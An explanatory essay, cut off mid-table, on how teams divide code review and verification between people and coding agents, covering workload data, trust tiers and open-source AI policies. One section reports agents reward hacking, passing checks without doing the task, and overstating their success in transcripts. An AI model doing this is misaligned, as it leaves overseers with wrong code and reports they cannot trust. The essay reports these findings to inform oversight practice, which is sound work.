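# How People and Coding Agents Should Divide Code Review and Verification

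## What code review does and what coding agents changed

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed software change, usually before it joins the team's shared code. Companies and open-source projects both rely on it, and until recently both the author and the reviewer were people. Coding agents have changed this. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base (a product's full source code), edits files, runs tools and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, so teams now have to decide which changes a person still reads, what other checks can replace reading, and what to do when a reviewer cannot follow the code.

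### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct a delivery address after paying. An engineer describes the task to a coding agent. The agent finds and edits the relevant files, writes some tests, runs them and submits a change, which is a proposed set of edits to the code base. GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, calls this a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

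Submitting the change starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on each change. If they pass, a reviewer opens the change and sees the old and new lines together with the agent's description. The reviewer might ask what happens if the parcel has already left the warehouse. The engineer passes the question to the agent, the agent revises the code, and the reviewer approves it. Someone then merges the change, or accepts it into the shared code base (Meta says "land"), and customers start to use it. If the change causes a failure in the running system that affects users or operations, the shop has a production incident, and the team may revert the change, which means undoing it after the merge.

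CI and code review are both forms of verification, which means producing evidence that code does what it must. Tests in CI catch only what somebody thought to test, so in this example every test could pass even though nobody had considered the parcel in transit. A reviewer can think of the parcel, but only if they are paying attention.

### The jobs of review

Code review is best known for finding faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a long line of earlier research in which review also spreads knowledge, brings newcomers into a project, keeps team members aware of each other's work and enforces the team's rules.

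Code review also protects the design. A change can pass every test and still do damage, for instance by adding a second way to store addresses when the shop already has one. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, describes a correct refactor (a reorganisation of code that doesn't change its behaviour) of a feature that the company will drop next quarter. Only someone who knows the company's plans would object to the refactor.

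Reviewers also learn the code they read. If the engineer who wrote the address form leaves, the reviewer may be the only other person who knows roughly how it works. A junior engineer who gets good comments on one change applies them to the next.

Approval also makes someone answerable for a change, but who that is has become less clear now that agents can write and review code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Asked about a change that one AI agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% of respondents held the person who requested it accountable for how it behaves in production, and 14% held the approver accountable (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI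 agents that...*).

A team can find a substitute for code review in one of these jobs and lose the others without noticing. For example, better tests may find more faults than a tired reviewer does, but the team won't learn how the code works from them.

### Why review no longer keeps pace

Code review used to keep up because writing code was slow. Danjou, whose firm Mergify sells merge automation, estimates that one developer used to produce perhaps two changes a day and now produces five or six, while a reviewer can handle only as many as before. His firm's records show a smaller increase, from 1.3 changes per engineer per working day in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026. Even a doubling is a problem if the time available for review stays the same.

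*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) provides the fullest measurement, though from a single company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized business-software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times its early-2025 level, and the firm attributed about 90% of changes to AI in its own labels. Much of the reviewing had passed to AI reviewers, which are language models that comment on, approve or reject changes.

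| Measure at the firm that He and colleagues studied | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

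The firm's volume of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Most of the extra load was approvals without comments, which roughly doubled per reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period.

Waiting times followed a similar pattern. Before the surge, 90% of changes that received a substantive human review were finished within about 63 hours. The time to finish that share peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The firm's overall waiting times recovered only because more changes skipped substantive human review.

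He and colleagues read their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were not unusually busy with bug fixes after their AI-written changes merged. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, though the share of changes that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. Revert counts leave out defects that nobody has traced yet, production incidents, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

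The size of the gain is also uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. In a stricter comparison within the same calendar months, AI use is estimated to have raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The firm did not limit AI spending and its leaders pushed strongly for AI use, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

Elsewhere, the strain on reviewers has shown up as delay. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* of October 2026, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found that developers using AI produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, with no statistically significant gain in completed software. The time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and reviewers left 35% more comments on each change. At the firm in He's study, people reviewed less instead,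 so a team that is short of reviewers seems to end up with either less human review or longer waits.

Half the respondents to the LeadDev survey said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. CodeRabbit has an interest in the second finding, but the company records above are consistent with it. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, but only 26% were very confident that they understand it as thoroughly as human-written code. Another 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether the code runs and passes its tests.

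### Who reviews agents' changes in practice

In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) used GitHub records to sort 25,264 agent-written changes by who reviewed and edited them. The changes were from May to July 2025 and came from 2,361 fairly popular projects using three agents (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code). In 78.9% of cases, one developer both reviewed the agent's work and added edits to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the change without editing it, so a single human handled nearly nine in ten changes. The 78.9% figure represents 19,488 changes, which is 77% of the full set, so the two percentages may have different denominators. Larger projects spread the work among more people, but one-person oversight was still the most common arrangement.

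Raida told the news site Help Net Security that changes with a single reviewer merged 81.2% of the time and changes with several reviewers or editors 80.3% (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*). These rates don't establish whether a second person improves the result, because reviewers decide what to merge, and a careless reviewer may merge as many changes as a careful one but choose worse ones. The two groups also did different work, with new features most common under a single reviewer and repairs most common under several people. The data don't include reverts or later bug fixes.

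The one developer who handles a change may also be the person who asked the agent for it. If that person counts as the author, nobody else has reviewed the change. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two roles in their GitHub data and found that 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. They also found that if the invoking developer counts as an independent reviewer, the comparison reverses and agents' changes appear better reviewed than people's.

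Other counts from GitHub also mostly show few traces of outside scrutiny. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged changes that a person and an AI produced together received no review or comment from anyone else. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found recorded reviews on 71% of agents' changes, but agents alone supplied more than half of those reviews. By its figures, a person left a visible trace on roughly 30% of the changes, and about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent.

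Someone may have reviewed a change even if GitHub shows no feedback or edits. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent changes by hand and found neither a round of feedback nor a reviewer's edits in 79.1%. Feedback or edits appeared on 29 of 49 Copilot changes but only one of 167 Codex changes. Carelessness among Codex users probably does not explain the whole difference, because some may have resolved their objections with the agent before it submitted the change, in conversations that GitHub does not record.

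Practice has also changed since 2025. Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, which is the usual level for human-written changes. The firm in He's study moved the other way over roughly the same period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an October analysis of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, may help explain the disagreement. Another person reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI involvement, and AI changes were reviewed less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific users probably account for it. The review rate is below 30% for people who operate whole fleets of agents, but it was already below average for them before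 agents arrived, at about 50% in early 2024.

### Why practitioners think review fails

Counts of comments and approvals cannot show why a reviewer skimmed. Agarwal and colleagues looked for causes in what practitioners write in public. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, and had a language model give passages short labels, with a verbatim quotation for each label. The researchers then used the labels to build a map of 26 factors and 67 causal links by hand.

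Most accounts begin with the volume of changes to review. Reviewers with too many changes in the queue read less closely, and after some weeks they also care less. Several engineers found that reading AI-written code for hours drained them more than writing code ever had. Review also takes time away from programming, which many regard as how they learned to review.

A separate complaint is that agents' code looks safe because it is clean and conventional, and one practitioner says this "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". The measured evidence for this is mixed at best. At He's firm, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Those reviewers do not seem to have lowered their guard, although the changes may simply have been harder.

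Even an attentive reviewer has trouble judging code without knowing why it was written. A human author can explain why the code checks the warehouse before it saves the address. If an agent wrote the change, perhaps no person ever thought through that reason, so the reviewer has to work out the code's purpose before judging whether the code achieves it.

Practitioners fear that these problems make each other worse. A reviewer who skims doesn't learn how the code works, and the team accumulates what they call comprehension debt, which is code that nobody on the team understands. The next change to that code is then harder to review, which encourages more skimming. Some practitioners describe things that counteract this cycle, such as a habit of distrusting agents' code or a rule that "the AI did it" is no excuse. Practitioners disagree on whether automated review improves code quality and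 security.

All of this is still an untested theory, as Agarwal and colleagues stress. Public writing of this kind over-represents early adopters and people with something to sell, and a language model may have written some of the documents.

### Four proposals and four questions

Practitioners and researchers have drawn four different lessons from the same pressure:

- A person should understand every change, and answer for it, before it merges.
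- Checking should depend on the type of change, with changes sorted into trust tiers, classes that share one rule on who or what must check them before merging.
- Teams should verify critical code paths, meaning code whose failure would do serious harm (login, payments, permissions, data migration), against a specification, a statement of what the code must do that stands apart from the code.
- Agents should review agents, while people supervise the process and handle escalations, the decisions that need someone with more knowledge or authority.

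Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a team should mind owning code that none of its members understand, but much of it is about facts. How well do people catch faults in agent-written code, especially under overreliance, where they accept a system's incorrect output because they trust it too much? Can a team judge the risk of a change before anyone has read it? Does an AI reviewer provide an independent check, or does it miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code? When a reviewer cannot understand a change, which remedies restore that understanding, and which only move the decision to someone else?

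## The view that a person should understand and answer for every change

The most conservative of the four proposals keeps the old rule of code review. Agents may write the code, but a named person must understand each change before it merges and answer for it afterwards.

In the online shop example, parcels might start going to old addresses some months after the merge. Someone who understood the change would know what the code should do and which parts of the shop it touches, so they would know where to start looking. Without such a person, the shop can ask an agent for a diagnosis, but nobody on the team can tell whether it is right. Understanding helps before the merge too, because a reviewer who knows why the code checks the warehouse can think of a case the tests leave out. Understanding each change also keeps comprehension debt from building up.

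The rule requires a named person because shared responsibility is easy to neglect. Respondents to the LeadDev survey disagreed about who is accountable for a change that only AI has reviewed. Colleagues who disagree about this can each assume someone else reviewed the change closely.

### Reading, understanding and answering

People who hold this view often treat three separate claims as one: that someone must read the code, that someone must understand it, and that someone must answer for it. Reading a change means going through its lines. Understanding it means being able to explain why it works and predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried. Answering for it means putting one's name to it, dealing with the questions and failures that follow, and taking the blame if it was a mistake.

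A person can read a change, understand it, or answer for it without doing the other two. A reviewer can read every line of the address form and still not know why it checks with the warehouse. An engineer who directed the agent step by step may understand the design without having read all the tests, and a manager can answer for a release without ever having opened it.

Reading a change, understanding it and answering for it also take different amounts of effort. Reading time is roughly proportional to the number of lines, but understanding a five-line change to an unfamiliar part of the system may take a day. Promising to answer for a change takes no effort, so this requirement is the easiest of the three to write into a rule and to turn into a formality.

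In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) distinguish carrying out a change from having the authority to accept the risk that remains. They imagine an order system in which "cancelled" covers both orders that customers cancel and orders that lapse because payment never came. The company wants a separate status, "expired", for the lapsed orders. Agents can quickly add it throughout the code, but someone has to decide what happens when a payment arrives after the deadline, and someone has to accept the risk that old client software may mishandle the new status. If the order team and the payments team each have a veto, two people must agree. Running more agents doesn't add anyone with the authority to accept these risks. Wang and Liu offer this as theory and have not yet tested it.

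Reviewers seem to look for signs of all three. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. The respondents did not treat AI authorship in itself as a reason to reject a change. They were willing to spend time on an agent's change if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, testing beyond CI, a contributor who responds to questions and an identifiable owner after the merge. Rahman and colleagues call the work that falls on the reviewer when the reasons, the testing or the owner are missing "reviewability debt". The answers describe what respondents believe they do, partly in response to invented scenarios, and may make their behavior look better than it is.

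### Why good results may not be enough

The main alternative to understanding code is iteration. A team runs what the agent wrote, looks at the results and has the agent fix whatever seems wrong, assuming that mistakes will eventually surface. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, has described stages of automation in which a team stops asking whether anyone read the code and instead asks what information the model lacked. The following argument against relying on iteration alone was developed with AI safety research in mind.

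This view starts from the claim that checking real software against its specification takes judgement, which is hard to dispute in most cases. No specification contains everything the code must do, and the trade-offs between speed, security and reliability often become clear only during design. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in the formal language Lean, but few products or experiments take that form.

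On this view, iteration removes only the errors that show up in what the team monitors, such as test results, performance figures or an AI judge's ratings. An error that leaves all of these looking normal will remain however many rounds the team runs.

The agent is also working towards those same signals, so it may satisfy them without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. The SpecBench benchmark compares how agents do on tests they can check their work against with how they do on held-out tests. Among the worst cases (the 90th percentile), the gap grows by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. Most of the failures came from edge cases and interactions between features, and deliberate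 cheating was less common. That weakens the claim that agents game their tests, but either way the team has wrong code that passes the tests.

The trend over time is less clear. Newer models usually cheat less on a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible problems, compared with 45% for earlier Opus models. But teams also give newer models harder work, and reward hacking increases with difficulty.

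A team also can't rely on an agent's account of its own work without checking it. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the Docent team found that agents overstated their success in 34.7% of transcripts in the SWE-chat collection, but in only 5.7% of transcripts from inside the company Transluce. An AI model judged the transcripts, and people spot-checked its judgments. The two rates differ sixfold, so neither is a safe estimate for any particular team.

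Another part of the argument is that researchers look for a bug when their method fails unexpectedly, but are more likely to accept the result when it succeeds unexpectedly. Errors that make the work look good therefore last longest. No automated checker has yet been shown to find such errors reliably, and expert reading is one of the few checks that don't depend on the same signals. On this view, a team should therefore understand the code, even though understanding alone won't make it correct.

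This view is most convincing for work whose failures go unnoticed. Suppose an agent writes an experiment that compares several training methods, and the scoring code has a bug. The tests pass because they check only that data moves through the program properly. The team adopts a poor method and drops a better one, and no user ever complains. In safety research, a team might wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe and discover the mistake only after release. Ordinary software has similar cases, such as a permission check that lets the wrong employee read medical records.

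The argument is weakest where failures are obvious, quick to appear and easy to undo. If an agent breaks the layout of a web page, someone will notice within the hour and revert the change, whether or not anyone understood it. So the argument doesn't justify a rule that covers every change. Its last step also doesn't follow, because even if automated checks miss these errors, human readers may miss them too. Experiments on fault detection can measure how often readers catch them.

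### Yang's two arguments

Edward Yang, a developer of the machine-learning library PyTorch, argues in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* that review within a team should mainly bring its members into agreement with each other. His example is overly defensive code. Agents tend to wrap operations in error handling, or to check a variable's type when the rest of the system already guarantees it. Yang could send his comments straight to the agent if he only wanted the extra checks removed, but he writes to the colleague who submitted the change because that colleague did not see a problem. The colleague may not have read the code, and should, or may disagree with Yang about what the system guarantees, in which case the two need to talk. Once they agree, the colleague can correct the agent alone and bring Yang back in when the change is ready.

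The person who submits the change then does most of the work of understanding it. When an agent proposes a fix that Yang doesn't understand, or that looks hard to understand, he tells it to try another way until the result is obviously correct. He is also willing to throw the code out and start again, since he didn't type it. This partly answers the complaint that understanding agents' code is too slow, because an author can ask for code that is easier to understand.

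The approach depends on colleagues working together long enough to learn from each other, and two people who agree can still share a blind spot. Yang also says that language models have no memory, so the team has to maintain a shared understanding of what the system should do. One reader replied that instruction files and memory features already store some of that knowledge. A file can record that the team dislikes defensive code, but somebody still has to settle the disagreement that leads to such a rule.

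Yang also argues, in *Vibe Coding Design Study*, that code where mistakes are serious should be indistinguishable from what its author would have written by hand, with the model only saving typing. He compares such code to a mathematical proof, which people rarely understand in a lasting way until they have worked through the steps themselves. He therefore steers the agent closely and interrupts it when it goes wrong. He writes that an agent left to run alone for an hour produces code that isn't yours, which you then have to work to make your own.

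Yang does not apply this standard to everything. For him, asking whether code needs review is a way of asking whether its quality matters. Quality matters more if the code does something irreversible, has many users, handles money or private data, or has no automated tests. It matters less if the code is disposable, its output is easy to check, or people can return to an old version. His example is tlparse, a tool that turns program logs into web pages. People all over Meta rely on it to diagnose failures, so the stakes are higher than its lack of side effects suggests. Yang once reverted a change that added coloured highlighting because the highlighting made long files slow to process and harder to search.

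The essay responds to a colleague who could get an agent to write new JavaScript features for the tool but could hardly find anyone able to review them. If authors must be able to write the code themselves, a team loses much of the benefit of using agents in languages its members don't know. Yang suggests putting such features in a separate experimental version, where people can try them before anyone depends on them.

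### How open-source projects have written the rule down

Open-source projects have had to turn these ideas into rules because they receive changes from strangers. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the 1,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 78% allow AI help (51% welcome it and 27% merely permit it), 51% require contributors to disclose it, and 74% require human involvement. The disclosure figure is slightly too high because it includes Electron, a framework for desktop applications whose policy only encourages disclosure.

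A larger follow-up measures some of the three claims separately. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified by hand 281 policies from the 2,000 most popular projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, but only 43.4% make the contributor accountable. The rest don't mention accountability. "High involvement" covers reviewing, understanding, testing and similar duties, so the 67.3% figure doesn't show how many specifically require understanding.

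Projects differ widely in what they expect contributors to understand and answer for. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI tools. The Requests project, a Python library, asks contributors to take ownership of every line and remove any label crediting an AI. A small project called gemini-voyager tells contributors they need not fully understand every line an agent wrote. Under the policy for uv, a Python packaging tool, contributors answer for what they publish and maintainers for what they merge.

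In the larger sample, 83.3% of policies permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Hora and colleagues see no move towards restriction since their earlier count, but both the sample and the categories changed. The earlier study counted policies that discourage AI, while the later one counted policies that forbid it, a narrower group.

The Linux kernel and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, both publish their rules in full.

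| Question | Linux kernel | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Must the submitter read the code? | Yes, all AI-generated code | Yes, before asking anyone else to review it |
| Must they understand it? | No explicit requirement | They should be able to answer questions about it |
| Who answers for it? | The human submitter | The contributor, who always counts as the author |
| May an agent submit work by itself? | No, a person must send it | No, with one approved exception |

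The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires every contributor to add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents must not add this line, because only a human can legally make that certification. The line shows who is responsible for a patch but does not show that the person understood it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the rules arrived with Linux 7.0 and asked for an "Assisted-by" label on patches that had AI help. According to Hora and colleagues, the project has since stopped requiring model names, to avoid giving software companies free advertising.

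The Linux kernel rules require other evidence. An assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to reproduce it and to write, build and test a fix. The report must list any of these steps that proved impossible, since maintainers lose time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

LLVM adopted its rules after a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025, according to the commit message, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. LLVM's Project Council accepted them after finding broad community support. The LLVM AI Tool Use Policy comes closer than the kernel's policy to testing whether contributors understand their work, because reviewers can ask questions and expect answers. It strongly recommends that contributors write their own change descriptions. It also bars the use of AI tools on issues marked as good for beginners, on the grounds that automating them wastes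 a chance to learn.

The policy's "golden rule" is that a contribution must be worth the time it takes to review. LLVM calls unreviewed AI output "extractive" because the sender leaves the checking to the maintainers. A maintainer who suspects a violation posts a standard reply asking for justification, and can escalate to moderators if the contributor doesn't improve the change. The project counts a formal proof of correctness in a contribution's favour, so it accepts evidence other than a person's word.

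Written policies show what projects ask for, but nobody has established how often contributors comply. The rules are also new. Of 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and about half had already changed at least once.

### What developers are willing to hand over

Companies can't refuse their own engineers' changes as easily, and their rule depends partly on what developers want. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues surveyed developers at Microsoft for *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026). Microsoft sells AI coding tools and employs two of the five researchers. They invited 8,000 people, received 1,193 responses and kept 448 after removing incomplete, careless or empty ones. Participants described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models placed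 1,535 answers on a five-level scale from no AI to full automation. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the models.

In 74% of answers, developers wanted at least to approve AI's work before it took effect. In 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless a person stopped it, and in 16% they accepted full automation. The answers cover design, mentoring and other work as well as code. Most participants who discussed code review wanted to keep final approval, and one explained that approving a change "puts my name on it".

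Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, with odds about 18% lower for each standard deviation of felt accountability. But Choudhuri and colleagues found no clear link between accountability and either keeping the final approval or the overall level of autonomy. Developers were more likely to keep the final approval on tasks they saw as central to their profession, and more willing to give it up on demanding tasks. Naming someone as accountable may therefore not be enough to make them keep the final approval when the work is demanding.

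These are associations in one company's survey, and they concern preferences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the autonomy developers say they would accept from the autonomy they grant in practice. A person who wants to approve every change may still approve most of them without reading them.

### If people cannot read everything

The obvious objection is that people required to read every change will get into the habit of approving changes without reading them. The firm that He and colleagues studied is a warning, because reviewers there handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment. Such a rule could be worse than none, because the team may see that a person approved a change and skip other checks, even though the approval means very little.

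Choudhuri and colleagues warn of a similar problem they call deferred answerability, in which a person with only an optional veto may not look at a change until it has failed. They cite research finding that people reason more carefully when they know before making a decision that they will have to answer for it, but tend to defend the decision if they learn this only afterwards. They suggest requiring some real engagement with a change before approval, and holding developers accountable for how they reviewed it as well as for how it turned out.

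Those who hold the view reply more directly that a team should produce only as much as its people can review. The maintainers of Kilo Code, an open-source coding tool, ask contributors to keep no more than three changes open at a time. Wang and Liu propose delegating work more slowly when unverified changes pile up. Some advocates consider the slower pace a benefit in AI research, because it would keep automation from moving faster than people can follow.

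The reply is consistent, but acting on it means giving up a lot, and few have tried it. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions in project policies. Of these, 91 threatened to close the change and only three limited how many a person could submit. They also warn that such measures may put off good contributors. An open-source maintainer has no obligation to a stranger and can refuse a change, whereas a reviewer in a company has to deal with a colleague who has a deadline. At He's firm, the chief technology officer had told engineers to double their merged changes, and no reviewer could have imposed a limit against that instruction, because only the people who set the targets can do so.

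Even a team with a limit has to decide which changes need the most attention. Three small changes to a login system may deserve more attention than thirty to an internal report, and a rule that treats every change alike doesn't help the team choose.

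## The view that checking should depend on the type of change

Supporters of trust tiers accept that people can't read every change closely, so they want people to focus on the changes where their reading helps most. Under this approach, a team sorts changes into classes and writes down what evidence each class needs and who must approve it. For example, a spelling correction might merge as soon as its automatic checks pass, while a change to the login system needs a security engineer's approval.

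The case for this view is that reviewers can't give every change as much time as before when agents produce more changes. Suppose a team has six reviewers who each have an hour a day for review, or 360 minutes in total. If 18 changes arrive in a day, each can get 20 minutes. If agents raise the number to 40 and the reviewers divide their time equally, each change gets nine minutes. If the reviewers keep spending 20 minutes on each change, they can review only 18, and the team has to handle the remaining 22 another way.

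*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research advising reviewers to read no more than 200 lines an hour. At that pace, a reviewer covers about 67 lines in 20 minutes and 30 lines in nine minutes. The median change at He's firm was about twice that long, so a reviewer who spent nine minutes on it would either read half of it or skim it all.

Tiers also let a team spend more time on some changes than on others. The six reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each of four changes to login and payments and 20 minutes on each of nine others, leaving 27 to automatic checks. This works only if most changes can safely go unread. If 30 of the 40 belong in the strictest tier, each gets 12 minutes and the team gains little from sorting them. Supporters also assume that the extra minutes prevent more harm than the unread changes cause.

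When reviewers are overloaded, some changes go unread even if nobody planned it, as happened at He's firm. Written tiers at least let a team decide in advance which changes to leave unread.

### Ship, Show or Ask

The idea is older than coding agents. Ship/Show/Ask, a scheme from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives developers three ways to handle a change. They can "ship" it straight into the main code without review. They can "show" it by opening a pull request for colleagues to read, but merge as soon as the checks pass. Or they can "ask", and wait for discussion before merging. *Ship/Show/Ask* (2026), a developer's blog post that turns the scheme into a flowchart, describes it as a way to combine pull requests with trunk-based development, in which developers add their work directly to the main code.

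The motive is that people get tired of reviewing so many pull requests, stop paying attention and click "Approve", according to *A modern branching strategy*, a repost of the opening of the original article.

Under this scheme, the person making the change picks the category. The Thinking Traveller's *Getting past the bouncer*, written by a team that adopted the scheme, gives fixing a spelling mistake as an example of a change to ship. kartenmacherei's *Ship / Show / Ask* reserves shipping for trivial changes that involve no technical or architectural decision. It adds that this works best in code with high test coverage and static analysers (programs that look for faults without running the code).

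Leaving the choice to the author made sense when the author wrote the code and knew roughly what it affected. A developer who asked an agent for a change may know only what they asked for. They also want it merged, especially if their employer counts merged changes, so they have a reason to pick the quickest route. A team that uses agents therefore needs criteria that somebody else or a program can check.

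### What can define a tier

The type of change is the most natural criterion for deciding how to check it, because different types fail in different ways. A documentation fix can mislead a reader, while a database migration (a change to how stored data is organised) can destroy records. But a change may be labelled as the wrong type.

The files a change touches are easier to check, since a program can list them. Pivot's company handbook *Code Review and Approval* describes code ownership rules, which automatically request approval from named people when someone edits certain files. Pivot reserves these rules for production infrastructure and build tools, sensitive systems such as payments and billing, and the basic security layer. For ordinary features, the author invites two suitable engineers to approve the change. This method can miss a dangerous change in a file nobody thought to list.

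Reverting a change restores the code, but it doesn't recover deleted records or refund double charges. A team can check a change less strictly if reverting the code also undoes its effects.

Another criterion is how far a failure would reach. In the scheme that Target's *Review Scrutiny* describes, each pull request lists the number of approvals it needs. A change limited to internal comments and tests, or to unreleased code, needs one. A change to a public API, the interface through which other programs use the software, needs two, and a change to the team's own process needs three. The last rule makes sense if approvals are meant not only to limit danger but also to get agreement in advance from the people who must live with a change.

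The hardest criterion to use is the source's record, meaning how earlier changes from the same person or agent turned out. An agent's record may no longer predict the quality of its changes once its supplier replaces the underlying model or the team gives it harder work. Reviewers are also wary of relying on a person's reputation. Rahman and colleagues asked what makes an AI-written change from a newcomer credible, and 82.4% of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to early feedback, while only 23.4% gave great weight to an active GitHub profile.

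When the criteria give different tiers, the safest rule is to apply the strictest one. If a team averaged the tiers instead, a five-line change to the login system could get a light check because it is short and easy to revert.

Some organisations prefer not to sort changes into tiers. *Merge a Pull Request*, the guidance for developers of the British government's website GOV.UK, sets one rule for all GOV.UK applications. Two people from the Government Digital Service must review each change, and the author normally counts as one of them. With a single rule, nobody can put a change in the wrong tier, but a colleague has to spend time reviewing spelling corrections as well as login changes.

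### What reviewers would accept

Reviewers already distinguish sharply between types of change. Rahman and colleagues surveyed practitioners on how likely they would be, once a revision had passed CI, to accept it without asking for more explanation. Respondents rated eight types of change, first for human-written revisions and then for AI-generated ones. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

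| Type of change | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency (operations that run at the same time) | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

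The type of change affected willingness to accept a revision more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. Willingness to accept a human's revision was 78 percentage points lower for security-sensitive code than for cleanup, while the largest gap between human and AI revisions of the same type was 33 points. This supports basing checks on the type of change more than applying a single rule to everything an agent writes.

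The 33-point gap was for refactoring. Of the 239 respondents, 146 rated the AI refactoring lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. Someone who submits a refactoring is claiming that the code still behaves as it did, and passing tests support that claim only for the behaviour they cover. Reviewers may trust a colleague about the rest but not an agent. The gaps at the bottom of the table are small largely because few reviewers would accept those changes without an explanation, whether they came from a person or an agent.

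The question about human-written changes always came before the one about AI-written changes, and the second question put more emphasis on the need for human explanation. Both the order and the wording could have widened the gaps between the answers, so Rahman and colleagues treat those gaps as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship alone. The differences between types of change within each column are less affected, although they too come from imagined cases.

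Respondents also said which team guideline they would change to handle AI-written work better. Of 171 usable answers, 33.3% proposed replacing a general demand for tests with evidence matched to the type of change. For a migration, one respondent wanted an explain plan (the database's description of how it will run a query), the size of the sample table and a note on how to undo the change. Others wanted benchmarks for performance claims, screenshots for changes to what users see, and screen-reader results for accessibility work.

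A smaller group, 15.2%, proposed sending risky changes to the owner of the affected code or to another stakeholder. One person would require a domain owner to review changes to login, permissions and passwords, and another would have product or legal staff approve sensitive customer-facing wording. The question was open-ended, so the figure counts only people who suggested this unprompted, and the rest may not oppose it.

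### Schemes written for agents

A team that uses agents also has to decide how far to believe their reports. inference-sim's *Agent Trust Boundaries*, a standard from a software project, puts an agent's operations and claims into three tiers:

| Tier | What belongs in it | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Reading and searching files, output from the build and from automatic code checkers | None |
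| Verify-after | Editing code, creating files, refactoring | Run the build and the tests afterwards |
| Never-trust | "All done", "0 issues found", ratings of severity, claims about what the tests cover | A person, or a coordinating system with different evidence, must judge independently |

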